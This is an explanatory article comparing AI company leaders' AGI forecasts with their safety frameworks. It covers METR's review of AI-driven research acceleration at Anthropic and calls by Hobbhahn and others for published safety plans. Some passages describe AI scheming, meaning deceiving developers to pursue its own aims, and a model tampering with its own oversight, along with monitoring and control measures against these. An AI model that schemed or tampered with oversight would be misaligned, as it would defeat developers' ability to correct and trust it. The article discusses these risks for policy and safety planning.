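# Short AGI forecasts by AI company leaders and the safety plans their companies have published

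## The complaint and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are trying to build it, have said publicly that AGI or something close to it could arrive between 2026 and 2030. During 2025, critics complained that the companies' safety documents did not fit those dates. They argued that if the leaders meant the dates seriously, each company owed the public an account of how it would make such a system safe by then, and that none had published one.

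In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in which six outside experts graded seven AI companies. One of the experts complained that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe and controllable. The institute asked all seven to publish a first concrete plan, however imperfect. In December, after a further edition that covered eight companies, Euronews (2025) reported that the analysts still could not find a testable plan for keeping people in control. Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research had made much the same request as the institute in January 2025, in a post titled *What's the short timeline plan?* In the field, "short timelines" means the view that AGI or its near equivalent is likely, or at least plausible, within a few years, which here means by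 about 2030.

Four people speak most often for the companies. Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic. Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Demis Hassabis is the chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Shane Legg is a co-founder and its Chief AGI Scientist. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) listed the companies' dates for AGI as 2026 to 2027 for Anthropic, some time before 2029 for OpenAI and 2030 for Google DeepMind. The companies agree less than these close dates suggest, because they do not all have the same event in mind.

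### What the dates refer to

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Legg came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already coined it. Legg's own definition is fairly undemanding. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he means a machine that can do the kinds of mental tasks an ordinary person can do, and perhaps some others.

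Other definitions set different bars, mostly higher ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter. OpenAI has also used a looser phrase, which Stix and colleagues quote: "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is about "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is a much higher bar than Legg's.

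Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which has an unusually specific definition. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats the definition he first gave in 2024. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything a remote worker can, including a keyboard and the internet, and can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Unlike the other definitions, this one also requires that the computing resources used to train the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

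Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field. Powerful AI, described as the equivalent of millions of fast-working Nobel laureates, comes close to that definition, but AGI in Legg's sense does not.

Forecasts that name 2028 can refer to different systems. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, published by The Decoder, reports that Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which could also do things like devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later, and he ranks superintelligence above that. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, quotes Altman as saying at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence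 may be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centers could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them.

Legg and Altman both name 2028 but forecast different things, so comparing only the years would wrongly suggest that they agree. Legg gives even odds of a machine with the mental range of an ordinary person. Altman expects the first form of something that Legg's sequence would put in the 2030s. It is also unclear how anyone would check Altman's second claim, since enough middling systems might together have more intellectual capacity than all the world's brains without any one of them being superintelligent.

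Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on which event is being forecast. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires the economy to put the machines to use. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and RAND researchers directed and checked it.) Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however. The report notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing even when they use the same definition.

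An automated AI researcher is a system that can do the work of a researcher at an AI company without human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses the term in a weaker sense, describing the aim as an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". This would be more advanced than the "research intern" that OpenAI says it already has, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

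Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, with people doing less and less of the work. Writers differ on how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and states that Anthropic is not there yet. Amodei's essay says the feedback loop has already started, because AI now writes much of the code that goes into the next AI. These two claims are compatible, though a headline could easily make them seem contradictory.

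These internal events matter to a debate about safety because they would probably come before any product launch. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to run inside the companies first. If such a system suffered from misalignment, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend, it would be pursuing those aims while it helped to build the next system. A company's internal safeguards therefore have to work by the date it forecasts for an automated AI researcher, regardless of when the public gets to use the model.

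### Forecasts, targets and warnings

Even with the event pinned down, a leader who names a year may be doing one of several things with it.

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen. *Frontier Watch*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a strict standard for one: it must give a checkable definition and a date, and the forecaster must lose something if it is wrong. The post's author is sceptical of company timelines and declares a conflict of interest. Legg's statement mostly meets the first two requirements. He gives a year, odds and a test, which is that the system passes all the typical human cognitive tasks and that teams of people with full access to its details search for months without finding a weak point. But no single outcome can refute a forecast of 50 per cent, so Legg will not have been clearly wrong if 2028 ends without minimal AGI.

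A target is what a company aims for. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he added, "We may totally fail at this goal". A company that misses a target hasn't thereby said anything false. But it has much control over its targets, since it decides how many people and how much computing power to put behind them, and a target is better evidence of its intentions than a forecast alone. In practice, targets and forecasts overlap. *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, in TechRadar, quotes Altman calling the same dates "plausible" in the livestream where he presented these plans, and people usually use that word for forecasts.

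A warning is a statement about what might happen, with or without a probability. *When AI builds itself* is a clear example. Anthropic writes there that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Amodei's essay is harder to classify because it also contains a loose forecast. Early on, he says he does not intend to convey "certainty or even likelihood" and that people have to do their best to plan anyway. Some paragraphs later, he assumes a decent chance that powerful AI arrives within one to two years and a very strong chance that it arrives within the next few.

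### Frameworks, plans, safety cases and risk reports

The word "plan" causes as much confusion as "AGI". *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a forum post, compares the companies' safety policies, but most people in the field would call one of its central documents, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework. A reader could conclude from the title that the critics had failed to look for the plans.

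A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Under Google DeepMind's framework, internal councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

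A safety plan could contain a rule like this invented one. Before staff at a company use a new model internally, they give it twenty research projects, each about a month's work for a skilled engineer. If the model completes ten or more without help, nobody may run it for research until the company has a monitoring system that catches 99 of every 100 attempts by the model to tamper with its own oversight. The rule specifies what to measure, what score triggers a response and what that response is. It would apply equally well in 2027 and in 2047, and much of its appeal is that people who disagree about timelines can all accept it.

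Now suppose the company's chief executive has told an interviewer that such a model will probably exist by 2028. The rule doesn't specify who is building the monitor, how many people they have, whether anyone knows a method that could reach 99 in 100, or when the monitor should be ready. If it won't be ready until 2031, the company will spend three years with a finished and very valuable model that it has promised not to use, while its competitors carry on. The company may have thought hard about that situation, but the framework doesn't show whether it has.

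A safety plan has to cover these matters by stating what a company will do, by when and under which assumptions, to keep AGI safe as the company builds and uses it. For the invented company, it would name the team building the monitor, set dates for a first working version and for the test against tampering, and state what the company will do if the test goes badly. A matching plan is a safety plan that would be ready by the date the company's own leaders forecast, which here is 2028. The critics of 2025 were asking for matching plans. The Future of Life Institute's index graded companies separately on their safety frameworks and on their strategy for existential safety, so a respectable framework could not substitute for a missing strategy.

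A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. It is narrower than a plan and normally comes later. The invented company could write one only when it had both the model and the monitor. It would argue that this model, working in this research department under this monitor, poses an acceptable risk, and it would cite the results of the tampering tests. A plan might well promise a safety case by a certain date.

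A risk report is a company's published assessment of the risks its current models pose and the safeguards on them. A company could therefore publish thorough risk reports several times a year without publishing anything about the system its chief executive expects in two years. Likewise, an excellent plan for 2028 is no evidence that the model running today is safe.

The complaint has drawn three replies. The first is that the forecasts are too uncertain to oblige anyone to publish a plan with dates. The second is that the forecasts are partly promotional, so they are poor evidence of what company leaders really expect. The third is that the companies do have adequate planning internally but keep it private for security or commercial secrecy.

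## What the company leaders forecast, and how the forecasts stand in December 2026

Anthropic has given the earliest dates of the three companies. In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay in which he first defined powerful AI, and wrote that it could come as early as 2026. That was the earliest date he thought possible, not his best guess. Stix and colleagues quote a firmer forecast he made a few months later, in 2025, that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027.

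In March 2025 Anthropic adopted the forecast as its own, telling the White House science office that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. This is the fairest statement to hold the company to, because it was a company submission that Anthropic wanted officials to act on, while a chief executive's essay can be read as his personal view. The period it gave is almost over. Amodei's essay of January 2026 was less specific. The "decent chance" he assumed there runs to January 2028, and he gave no end date for his "very strong chance".

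Amodei also made a smaller forecast in March 2025 that is easier to check. According to Stix and colleagues, he said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. This was a bold forecast, because a few months earlier Google had been using AI to generate just over a quarter of its new code.

Altman's statements are harder to compare because he keeps changing the event he forecasts. In *Reflections*, from January 2025, he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Stix and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI expected AGI some time before 2029. In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that can work out novel insights. The research targets followed in October 2025 and are the only one of these forecasts to give a month. The remark about early superintelligence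 came in February 2026.

Google DeepMind's forecasts are later and span a wider range. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", published in April 2025, describes AGI by 2030 as plausible. This is a weak claim, since even an event with a one-in-five chance can be called plausible. Stix and colleagues report the word accurately, but they list 2030 next to the other companies' dates as if all of them were the same sort of forecast. In March 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. Legg's even odds for 2028 are for minimal AGI. If that arrives in 2028, his forecast puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034.

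| Speaker and date | Event | Year given | Stated confidence | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | "Could" | Earliest date |
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 to 2027 | "Most likely" | Forecast |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code, then essentially all | June to September 2025, then March 2026 | "I think", then "may" | Forecast |
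| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expected, without odds | Forecast |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | One to two years, or the next few | "Decent chance", "very strong chance" | Warning with a loose forecast |
| Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | "May" | Forecast |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI | Before 2029 | No odds | Forecast |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that work out novel insights | 2026 | Likely | Forecast |
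| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | "We may totally fail" | Target |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | The same caveat | Target |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early versions of true superintelligence | About 2028 | "May" | Warning with a loose date |
| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Exceptional AGI | By 2030 | "Plausible" | Planning assumption |
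| Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI | 2030 to 2035 | A range, without odds | Forecast |
| Legg, 2025 | Minimal AGI | 2028 | 50% | Forecast |

The critics' complaint therefore applies more strongly to some companies than to others. Anthropic's forecast window ends less than two years after its submission, so a plan that matched the forecast would have to be nearly finished now. OpenAI has fifteen months until its target date for an automated researcher. Google DeepMind has about three years if its deadline is 2030. It may have less time, though, because Legg gives even odds of a minimal AGI by 2028, and a laboratory could put thousands of copies of one to work on research.

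### The forecasts that have come due

Amodei's forecast about code came true late, at least at his own company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's statement that by November 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. His window for 90 per cent had closed in September 2025. Anthropic may have passed the mark before it published the figure, so the forecast came true there at most fourteen months late. He also didn't specify whose code he meant, and the whole software industry would be a much harder test than one AI company. The figure is self-reported, as are nearly all the numbers the companies publish about their own research.

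OpenAI says it met its first target on time, when it announced its research intern in September 2026. But OpenAI set the target, chose a modest definition and took the measurements itself. Pistillo and colleagues relay OpenAI's figure that by November its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures activity rather than results, since agent time spent on an unneeded experiment raises it as much as time spent on one that finds something. The second target is a researcher due in March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards it.

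Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors between 2027 and 2028, without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI's description of its 2028 target, which keeps the automated researcher under human supervision. The difference matters for planning because a company can rely on human supervisors to catch some of the problems that arise in the research.

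Anthropic's index of AI's role in its own research sorts work into six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "AI collaborates", the model does large pieces of a job under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. Anthropic puts more than 90 per cent of its research work at that level or above. At the next level, Claude "leads" the work. Anthropic says the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

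There are reasons to be cautious about extrapolating from this steep increase. The series covers six months at one company, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect judging its own contribution. The share also doesn't show which quarter of the work Claude leads. Claude presumably takes over routine work first and judgement about what to research last. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at the companies still set the higher-level direction and make the decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as whether to release a model.

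### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best check on Anthropic's account comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's report of 5 November at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers interviewed about fifteen key staff and saw data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

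They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

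METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. The current pace is 1.9 times the old one, and 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

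METR listed several reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress on those may be faster than progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. However, further automation could make the estimate too low. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in that conclusion.

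All of this is hard to check from outside. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

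Public data can't confirm the recent acceleration that METR attributes to AI-assisted research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past scores on four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and first appeared in 2024. The acceleration METR describes is more recent. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump. Anthropic's own estimate, published in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released.

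METR published a separate review the same day of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates its progress.

Staff estimates deserve much less weight. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Heavy users of an earlier Anthropic model gave similar estimates, with a median of two times and a mean above three. In a forum thread on the subject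 in *wunan's shortform*, a commenter rejected those numbers, citing a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

Counting code avoids self-assessment but requires other assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. He argued that if a line of code is still worth what it used to be, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumed value of a line, which may have fallen, since a model can easily write two hundred lines where an engineer would have written forty.

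Even if a figure for researchers' output is correct, overall progress may have sped up by less, because research at these companies also needs computing power for experiments. An engineer who writes code twice as fast doesn't get twice as many chips to run it on. Lifland and colleagues therefore treat a 1.7-fold increase in the overall pace of progress as much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in what each employee gets done.

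### Anthropic's date against Anthropic's definition

Amodei defined powerful AI by what the system can do, and none of these measures is a test of whether a system meets that definition. Anthropic is closer to meeting some parts of it than others.

The requirement closest to being met is probably that the system use the tools of a remote worker. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. The definition also requires enough computing power to run millions of fast copies. Anthropic could meet this requirement even with only 30,000 agents running, because it concerns how many copies the computers used for training could run if the company used them for that purpose.

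The evidence is least favourable on AI's ability to work alone for days or weeks. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. McCandlish, summarising METR's findings, wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. This could mean that Claude can't manage alone, or only that it works much faster than the people instructing it.

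The last requirement is that the system be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In November 2026 Common Dreams reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. Nobody had verified it. A correct proof would be extraordinary, but it would be the joint work of a professional mathematician and a model in a single field. Mathematics suits current systems unusually well because proofs can be checked, so success there is weak evidence about biology, where someone has to run experiments to test a claim.

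On the public evidence, Anthropic does not have powerful AI in December 2026, and the "late 2026" half of its forecast window is almost over. For the forecast to come true in the other half, Claude would have to go within a few months from leading about a quarter of one company's research to outperforming the best people in most fields, which looks unlikely. Some doubt remains because METR saw results from internal models that the public has not seen, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training the latest of them only in September or October.

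People who expected slow progress have not forecast well either. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined Anthropic's forecast in November 2025. wunan's thread lists the trajectory in his post among the most aggressive scenarios then in circulation, but his own expectation was much lower. According to thezvi, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the top of his range is the bottom of METR's. Anthropic will probably miss its date, but planning around Greenblatt's number would have left someone further behind events this autumn than planning around Anthropic's.

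### How outside forecasters have moved

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes them regularly, show how much such dates can shift in twenty months. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. By the end of the year the group thought this was too fast. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his prediction to "around 2030", and gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence in the group's model. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent.

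Forecast timelines then shortened again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, they shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

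The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would choose automated researchers with no people over the best human team in the world with no AI, though it might still want both. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027.

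The group also forecasts AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, its closest equivalent to powerful AI. Its members give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that this arrives by the end of 2027, about nine months after Anthropic's window closes. So even forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion next year are unsure whether a system like the one Anthropic described will exist by then.

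The forecasters explain their reasoning, so readers can judge how strong it is. One method extends the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments are worth running) and gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the parameters. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the simulated futures from their full model that match METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

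The February date is the most alarming and probably the least reliable. Before METR's report, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The date therefore comes from a small fraction of runs in a model that had just failed a test. The forecasters looked into why it failed but reached no strong conclusions. They also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

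The methods also aren't independent of one another, which is a more basic weakness. The benchmark scores, the automation levels and the employees' estimates all come from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single influence on their change of mind. Their agreement with Anthropic's leaders is still some evidence, because they were free to disagree and had expected later dates for much of the year. But the agreement is based largely on one company's data, and only METR and Anthropic have seen the most informative part of it.

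Other outsiders forecast dates from a year to decades later. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite has a median of 2047, but it asked about a more demanding event, and the respondents answered before any of the evidence from 2026 existed. The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz both make their dates conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. In September, Amodei publicly asked the industry to slow development deliberately, while METR's researchers were still working inside his company.

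## The argument that a short forecast creates a duty to publish a plan

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, posted on 2 January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn gave dates for AGI that he found plausible and argued that even people who expect it later should prepare for those dates. He described the post as low-effort and as his own opinion, not necessarily that of his colleagues at Apollo Research, and asked readers to come up with something better.

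### Hobbhahn's post

His median timeline ran to 2030.

| Year | What Hobbhahn expected AI to do |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, fairly reliably; tasks of two to four hours when developers work hard to get the best out of a model |
| 2025 | Tasks of two to four hours reliably; sometimes research of middling quality |
| 2026 | Eight-hour tasks reliably; sometimes research that a top conference would accept |
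| 2027 | Replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss in capability |
| 2028 | Work as 10,000 to a million automated researchers; automate almost any knowledge job |
| 2029 | Do more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024, helped by much better robotics |
| 2030 | Run as billions of superhuman systems throughout society, including politics and the military |

Most of Hobbhahn's forecast for the years after 2027 depends on his entry for 2027, because he expected automated researchers to speed up software progress enormously. He acknowledged Tamay Besiroglu's argument that limited hardware might hold this back. He also thought AI might replace a top researcher as early as the end of 2025, which didn't happen. His 2027 date has held up better, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a similar milestone that year.

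Hobbhahn could see why someone would have a later median forecast, but argued that they should still treat his timeline as plausible, for example with a probability above 10 per cent. He thought this was enough to require a plan. He didn't derive the figure. The right threshold depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much a plan would help, so for a catastrophe it could be well under 10 per cent.

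Hobbhahn then imagined advising a company that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027. The company promises to carry out his plan but won't accept more than three months' delay. He wanted to be able to give it the best possible answer, and he admitted that his own suggestions were nowhere near sufficient. With so little room for delay, the company would have to rely on roughly the methods it already has. He therefore assumed no scientific breakthrough in safety, no major new treaty or American or British law, and an AGI built much like the models of 2024. He also assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing.

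Under those assumptions, Hobbhahn thought a company had to achieve at least two things. One was to secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by the time the model could replace a top researcher. Anyone who steals the weights can use the model without the developer's precautions. Hobbhahn asked for at least the fourth of five security levels in a report on protecting weights. A commenter replied that the most capable states would still be able to steal weights protected at that level if they made it a top priority. Hobbhahn doubted that companies could meet every recommendation for the fifth level within two or three years.

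The other requirement is that the first AI to greatly speed up research, say by ten times, is not successfully scheming, which means deceiving its developers to pursue its own aims. Hobbhahn hopes the developer will use this AI for safety research, so that it does a century's worth of human work in less than a year and the results help make the next system safe. That would fail if the AI were scheming. To guard against this, he proposed keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest, monitoring their reasoning and actions, adding controls that work even against a scheming model, studying how scheming arises, and improving tests and security. He compared these measures to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has considered seatbelts or airbags.

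Hobbhahn wrote that a plan missing any one of the essential measures would very likely end in catastrophe. A commenter thought this was much too strong. Taken literally, it means disaster is very likely if a developer has no second line of defence, even if the first research-accelerating AI reasons in readable, honest language and the developer monitors that reasoning. The commenter thought the monitoring would very probably be enough for that system, and couldn't see how anyone could think disaster very likely in that case without expecting Hobbhahn's full plan to fail as well.

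Hobbhahn accepted the criticism and replied that a missing measure would push the risk above what humanity should accept, which is far short of certain catastrophe. His case for having a plan still holds, because a risk well below certainty is reason enough to plan. But the concession makes his list less useful for grading companies, since a company that skips one item may have made a defensible choice.

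Another commenter objected that the post covers only what companies should do if governments stay out and everyone has to rely on technical tools. The commenter wanted a plan that also covered warning senior officials, preparing proposals in case governments suddenly want them, and deciding what the trailing companies should do if one competitor pulls far ahead. American governments have changed course quickly before, for example after the attacks of September 2001. Hobbhahn answered that he would love to see someone write such a plan.

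This gap is more serious than the overstatement about catastrophe. A company can monitor its own models but can't stop a competitor from building an unsafe one, so its plan could at best cover its own part of the problem. Another commenter noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a rough equivalent of OpenAI's o1 model nine weeks after the original, and asked how Hobbhahn's plan would help if someone else built dangerous AI just as quickly.

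Hobbhahn also ranked the audiences for a company's plan. The company should first tell its own important decision-makers what the plan is and whether it is still undeveloped. Ideally, the internal version would state how much risk the leadership will take, so that employees would know if their leaders accept more risk than they do. Outside experts come next. They would see everything under confidentiality agreements and bring different incentives and independent thinking.

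Hobbhahn made his moral claim about the last audience, the public. He argued that something as powerful as AGI would affect almost everyone, so when a company says it is building it, almost everyone should be able to understand why they should or shouldn't expect it to be safe. He didn't expect companies to be as open as he wanted, because their public relations staff are cautious, but he thought a company could publish something much more detailed than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

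### The challenge of 2022

People had asked for published plans before the companies gave such short forecasts. On 1 December 2022, Bensinger and Yudkowsky (2022) posted *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. Rob Bensinger wrote it to share a point Eliezer Yudkowsky had made, and Nate Soares endorsed it. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. OpenAI had recently published its approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend, and proposed using AI to help solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for having a plan and publishing it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to produce and publish plans of their own.

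Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, secret or otherwise. Soares guessed that individual employees had plans or pieces of plans that the organisation hadn't agreed on. They hadn't shown the companies a draft, and Bensinger acknowledged that the information could be wrong or out of date.

Bensinger and Yudkowsky didn't expect events to follow any plan, but they valued plans because writing one makes a project state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice when two of them conflict. When new information overturns an assumption, the project can also see which other policies have to change. They accepted plans that branch where a company expects to learn something important later.

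They also accepted two reasons for leaving details out. A good idea can sound strange, and readers may dismiss it permanently if they first see it in a public document that has no room to explain it fully. A plan may also depend on a company's private knowledge of how to build AGI, and publishing that knowledge would help others build it sooner. These reasons justify leaving particular steps vague, but they don't excuse a plan that amounts to building AGI first and being conscientious about it afterwards.

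The challenge doesn't mention a date, and its reasons would apply equally whether a company expected AGI in five years or thirty. The 2025 complaint added a deadline, which came from the companies' own leaders.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the two posts and the leaders' forecasts support an argument of roughly this form:

1. A company is trying to build AGI, and its leaders say there is a substantial chance that it will arrive by a certain date.
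2. AGI could cause a catastrophe if the company fails to keep it safe.
3. Some of the necessary safeguards do not exist yet, and building them takes time.
4. Anyone building something that could cause a catastrophe by a certain date should have a plan for preventing it that is ready by then.
5. So the company should have a matching plan.
6. Publishing the plan, without its sensitive parts, would reduce the danger by enough to justify the cost, or else the company owes it to the public regardless.
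7. So the company should publish the plan.

Few people at these companies could comfortably deny the second step. Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety treats misalignment as one of the main risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out how odd such an admission would sound in any other industry. In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, Clark imagines Ford announcing that it can't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds of people, and calling this a long-term research challenge. Nobody would let a carmaker stop at that announcement. Anthropic makes similar admissions about its own products, so the comparison applies to it as well.

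A company could also comply with the fourth step by stopping building until it has a plan. Hobbhahn set this option aside by assuming that nobody would stop, but Zvi Mowshowitz did not set it aside. In November 2026 he wrote that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and that people need more time. On that view, there may be no possible plan that matches a company's short forecast, and a company that concluded this would have good reason to say so publicly.

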